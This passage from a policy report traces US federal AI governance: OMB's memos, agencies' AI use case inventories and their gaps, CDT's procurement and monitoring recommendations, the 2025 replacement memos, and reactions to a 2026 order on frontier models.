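OMB said it could not extend the memo to national security systems because the order expressly left them to a separate presidential memorandum. It added that the law limits which systems an agency can put in that category. That is a good answer on OMB's authority, but it does little to help someone whose immigration case depends on a system that a civilian agency shares with an intelligence agency. OMB also rejected the bans because agencies already had to avoid AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

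In July 2024, civil society groups sent a letter about what the separate national security memorandum should contain (Brennan Center 2024). They wanted the government to disclose which systems the memorandum covered and how agencies used them, and to report regularly to Congress. Biden issued the memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House), on 24 October, with a classified annex. *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett 2024) describes the accompanying framework as the counterpart to M-24-10. Jain contributed to an annotated edition of the memorandum, DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

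The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* reports that the framework divided the uses it regulated into prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel. Agencies had to follow minimum practices for the last two categories or seek a waiver every year. Biden banned some uses of AI in national security a few months after OMB declined to ban any in civilian agencies.

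## Public inventories, purchasing and what survived the order's repeal

Nobody outside an agency could judge whether it followed these rules without knowing what AI it used. The main source for this was the AI use case inventory, a public list in which each agency reports its uses. Trump introduced the requirement for these inventories in a December 2020 executive order. Congress later wrote it into law, so it did not depend on Biden's order.

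### From a system to an inventory entry

Agencies made mistakes at every step of adding an entry to their inventories. Staff first have to recognize that a tool counts as AI, and then decide whether they can disclose it. If they can, they describe it in a form and post the result on the agency's website.

For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) searched for the inventories in late 2022, months after the deadline for posting them. They identified 220 agencies that may have had to publish one and found no inventory for 168 of them, either separately or in a parent department's list. CDT cited this result to OMB in December 2023, giving the share of agencies without an inventory as three out of every four.

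That figure probably overstates the failure. Some of the 168 may have had no AI to report, and the rules didn't make clear whether they still had to file. Lawrence and colleagues also checked 49 agencies that an earlier study had found to be using machine learning. Of these, 23, or nearly half, had published nothing, which is a fairer measure.

The published lists also had large gaps. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory omitted Customs and Border Protection's face recognition system for travelers, even though the system had its own public website and six published privacy assessments. The Energy Department listed 45 uses from three offices, although its fossil energy office alone had claimed more than 60 AI projects.

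CDT reviewed the entries in the summer of 2023. Some agencies wrote a full paragraph, while others wrote a single line that was often too vague to show what a tool did or whom it affected. One entry from the National Institutes of Health read "Protection of Windows and Mac endpoints from Cyberthreats", which gives a goal without explaining what the AI does. An Agriculture Department entry named several statistical techniques but no purpose.

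Congress's audit office, GAO, examined the inventories of major civilian agencies the same year. Five agencies gave complete information and 15 had gaps or errors, according to a summary circulated by the Naval Postgraduate School. Two had listed tools they later decided were not AI.

### CDT's remedies

CDT wanted every entry to explain what information goes into a system, what the system predicts or decides, why the agency uses it and how the agency will measure success. For example, a benefits agency that scores claims could no longer write only "AI supports claims processing." It would have to give details such as that the system estimates eligibility from the application and payment history, that caseworkers see the score before they decide, and that the agency tracks how many denials are reversed on appeal, which a claimant's lawyer could use.

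Many of CDT's other requests were administrative but useful. It asked OMB to require fields that were optional, such as the source of the training data, and to build automatic checks into the form. It also wanted one central list with dated entries, an archive of old versions and a public list of agencies that had not filed. Without an archive, an agency could remove an embarrassing entry and few people would notice.

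CDT also wanted the inventory to show how agencies applied the minimum practices. Each entry would state whether the agency considered the use rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and why. It would include the reasons for any waiver and a link to the impact assessment, with figures on outcomes for each demographic group. OMB would publish a yearly review of whether agencies were granting waivers appropriately.

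OMB's draft exempted intelligence agencies from the inventory and let other agencies withhold sensitive law enforcement information. CDT feared that agencies would stretch this exception, even though OMB presumed many police uses to be risky. CDT proposed listing secret systems in a classified annex for overseers such as the congressional intelligence committees, GAO and the National Security Council. The public would not see the annex, but somebody outside the agency would know that a system existed.

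### What the 2024 inventories showed

OMB adopted much of this. It released expanded draft instructions for the inventories on the same day as M-24-10, according to FedScoop's *White House hopeful ‘more maturity’ of data collection will improve AI inventories*. FedScoop also reported that in December 2024 OMB posted a consolidated list of 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, up from 710 the year before. Agencies had to identify their rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses and report on the safeguards for them.

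Agencies did not have to publish their impact assessments. In M-24-10, OMB also did not adopt CDT's idea of a classified annex, and asked only for aggregate figures on uses that agencies could not list individually. Biden's national security framework came a little closer to that idea by having agencies report their high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser every year.

CDT senior policy analyst Quinn Anex-Ries told the news site Nextgov/FCW by email that some inventories contained much more information than before, but that agencies still documented their systems inconsistently and revealed little about how they judged risk. Washington Technology quoted the email in *Agencies report over 1,700 AI use cases* (2024).

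The numbers support that complaint. The Department of Veterans Affairs classed 145 of its 229 active uses as rights-impacting, while the Department of Health and Human Services classed only 4 of 271 that way. Both departments do a lot of medical work. Their systems may really differ that much, but it seems at least as likely that their officials interpreted the definition differently. The lists don't give enough detail to tell.

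Homeland Security first put 33% of its AI uses in the two risky categories, then cut the share to 20%, partly by downgrading several immigration tools, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. CDT had asked for a written justification with each classification for cases like this.

In *AI in Action*, the federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), gave an upbeat account of how many risky AI uses had the required safeguards. She reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal or opt out. She added that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases".

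Agencies received extensions for 206 of the 227 risky uses on the December list, according to ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). ICTworks calls this a 91% rate of non-compliance, which is too harsh, because OMB's rules allowed extensions and a system could need one for a single missing safeguard. Most agencies had done most of the work, but very few systems had every safeguard in place by the deadline.

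### Why CDT thought ordinary purchasing would fail

Agencies had built only about half of the listed systems in-house. For much of the rest, they depended on what vendors were willing to tell them. Varoon Mathur, who had coordinated the inventories at the White House, said in Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* that "a lot of the time we don't know what they're doing."

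CDT had raised the problem in its December 2023 comments. It covered the problem most fully the following April in *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), which drew on interviews with current and former officials and outside experts. Federal agencies had awarded more than $2 billion in contracts for AI services in fiscal year 2022.

In an ordinary purchase, the agency writes down what it needs, compares bids and checks that the delivered product meets the contract. This works well for products like desks, but an AI system can pass the same check and later perform worse because the world no longer resembles its training data. Engineers call this "drift".

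Suppose a vendor delivers a system that screens 10,000 benefit claims a month and gets 95% of them right. A year later the agency changes its application form, and accuracy falls to 85%, so the system makes 1,500 mistakes a month instead of 500. The vendor has delivered what it promised, and the contract may have four years left.

Federal budgets make this worse, since they usually assume a large initial expense followed by lower running costs. The difficulty of firing a vendor adds to the problem. An agency normally has to show that the vendor missed a clear performance requirement and give it several chances to fix the problem. Canceling may also interrupt a service that people rely on. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues saw a risk that agencies would put up with a poor system unless the contract set strong performance expectations and provided for monitoring.

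### CDT's advice, from market research to monitoring

CDT arranged its remedies by stage of the contracting process. During market research, the agency would send vendors a standard questionnaire about accuracy, training data, data protection and complaints. The questionnaire is useful only if vendors answer accurately, though, and CDT itself warned that vendors were exploiting confusion about what AI can do.

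CDT wanted agencies to test systems before choosing a vendor. Agencies already had the authority to demand demonstrations but often didn't use it. In its April filing to OMB, CDT (2024) listed what vendors should provide, starting with a definition of whatever they claimed to have measured. A vendor that says its text generator protects privacy, for example, should explain what that means. One possible test is to give the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages from its training data and record how often it reproduces the rest.

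Vendors would also break down their results by group and supply the individual test questions, answers and scores. To show why averages are not enough, CDT cited a published bias test that included an item about whether a civil servant was a bureaucrat or a beekeeper at heart. A model's score on that item is no use for measuring discrimination, and an agency that sees only the total would not know the item was there. Ideally, the agency could also try the system on its own examples.

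The contract would then set a deadline for a bias audit, if the vendor had not already done one, and another deadline for repairs. It would also bar the vendor from using agency data for anything except the service. CDT wanted government lawyers to review every contract involving AI, partly because vendors had used trade secret claims to block outside testing.

After the award, vendors would report regularly on performance, and agencies would hire independent auditors. This stage worried CDT most. Every expert it interviewed doubted that agencies were seriously planning to monitor systems after buying them. To give officials a reason to care, CDT proposed adding AI measures to the scorecard a House subcommittee uses to grade agencies' management of technology.

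CDT also wanted small companies to win more contracts, and warned agencies against needless requirements, such as a minimum model size, that would shut them out. That goal is in tension with requiring audits and detailed test results, which large vendors can afford much more easily than start-ups. CDT suggested that agencies provide data and other support, and consider competition as well as price. That would reduce the problem but not remove it. The heavier demands make most sense for systems that can cause somebody to lose a benefit or a job.

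### OMB's purchasing memo and CDT's other requests

OMB responded with M-24-18 in October 2024. Several of its terms were mandatory, although the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* describes it as recommendations. Vendors could not train their commercial products on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI had to let agencies carry out the minimum practices, including testing and monitoring after delivery. OMB also told agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier.

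OMB's guidance was close to CDT's advice on data, monitoring and competition. But OMB only encouraged agencies to involve legal, privacy and civil rights staff in planning, while CDT wanted a lawyer to review every AI contract.

CDT also wanted NIST to write a standard for AI impact assessments with low, moderate and high levels of risk, like the one it already had for information security. In March 2024, CDT and the software maker Mozilla led a letter urging the Commerce Department to protect open models, whose weights anyone can download. Biden had ordered the department to study the risks and benefits of these models. That July, the department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring the risks and advised against immediate restrictions.

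### The repeal and the replacement rules

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and also told OMB to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18. While OMB was revising them, CDT filed comments on the AI Action Plan, the new administration's general strategy. M-24-18's purchasing rules began to apply to new solicitations on 23 March 2025, two months after the revocation, and OMB replaced both memos eleven days later, on 3 April.

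Despite the rhetoric around the repeal, the replacement memos, M-25-21 and M-25-22, kept many of the earlier requirements. Agencies still had to have Chief AI Officers, keep AI inventories, assess impacts, test systems before use, monitor risky ones and offer people a way to appeal. OMB merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies a year to put the safeguards in place. Chief AI Officers could still grant waivers.

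OMB dropped mostly the provisions that had made the old rules a civil rights policy. M-25-21 no longer separately required agencies to look for and mitigate disparities between demographic groups. It also removed the right to opt out and the duty to notify people of harmful decisions. A claimant could still appeal a denial, but might not learn that AI had played any part in it. In its purchasing rules, OMB kept the limits on training with agency data and the warnings about dependence on one supplier, and added a preference for American AI.

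CDT saw the new memos as evidence that the parties agreed on the basic ideals, but had serious doubts about implementation. The next round of inventories justified those doubts. OMB still required agencies to publish inventories every year, as its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* confirms, and the lists kept growing.

| Inventory | Agencies | Uses | In the risky categories |
|---|---|---|---|
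| 2024, as of 17 December 2024 | 37 | 1,757 | 227 (13%) |
| 2024, as of 23 January 2025 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 (16%) |
| 2025 | 41 | 3,611 | 445 (12%) |

The first two rows come from successive versions of OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). The last row comes from an independent register, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, and counts high-impact AI under the new definition, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

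For each required safeguard, the register found no information for roughly seven in ten systems. It counted only 16 systems with a reported appeal process. A blank field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, but the public can't tell whether it is. In 2023, CDT had asked for compulsory fields and automatic checks to prevent such gaps.

### Jain on Trump's order for frontier models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which covers frontier models, the most capable AI systems. He opened it by taking credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration, then asked developers to share new models with the government before release so that officials could test them.

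Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called this a belated attempt to redo something the administration had "hastily dismantled" (Thompson, 2026, *June EO a 'Continuation' of White House Approach to AI, Lawyer Says*). He had a point, but the approaches differ. Biden required companies to report their own test results. Trump made participation voluntary, but companies that took part would let the government examine the model itself.

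Jain welcomed the order with reservations. In a statement that Thompson quoted, he called its testing and benchmarking programs "important to promote cybersecurity and address other risks". He also credited it with trying to avoid a mandatory licensing regime for new models. He found the implications of such a regime "deeply concerning". But he warned that the administration should not use the order to punish companies "for political or other arbitrary reasons".

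Officials who license models can block a release, and they can use that power to pressure a company for reasons unrelated to safety. A voluntary program can give them similar power if a company expects trouble for refusing. NetChoice, the trade group that had attacked Biden's order, similarly worried about how a future administration might use Trump's order.

The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement, but on 12 June the current administration's Commerce Department applied export controls to models from the developer Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that this and other steps amount to licensing in practice. Whether or not they legally count as licensing, they seem to create similar incentives, since a developer that has seen them will think hard before declining to share a model.

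On 29 September the White House announced another AI order and an accord with industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Jain had promised in June that CDT would closely monitor how the administration carried out the first order. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October the administration still had not published the framework for sharing models, so outsiders could not check which models it covered.
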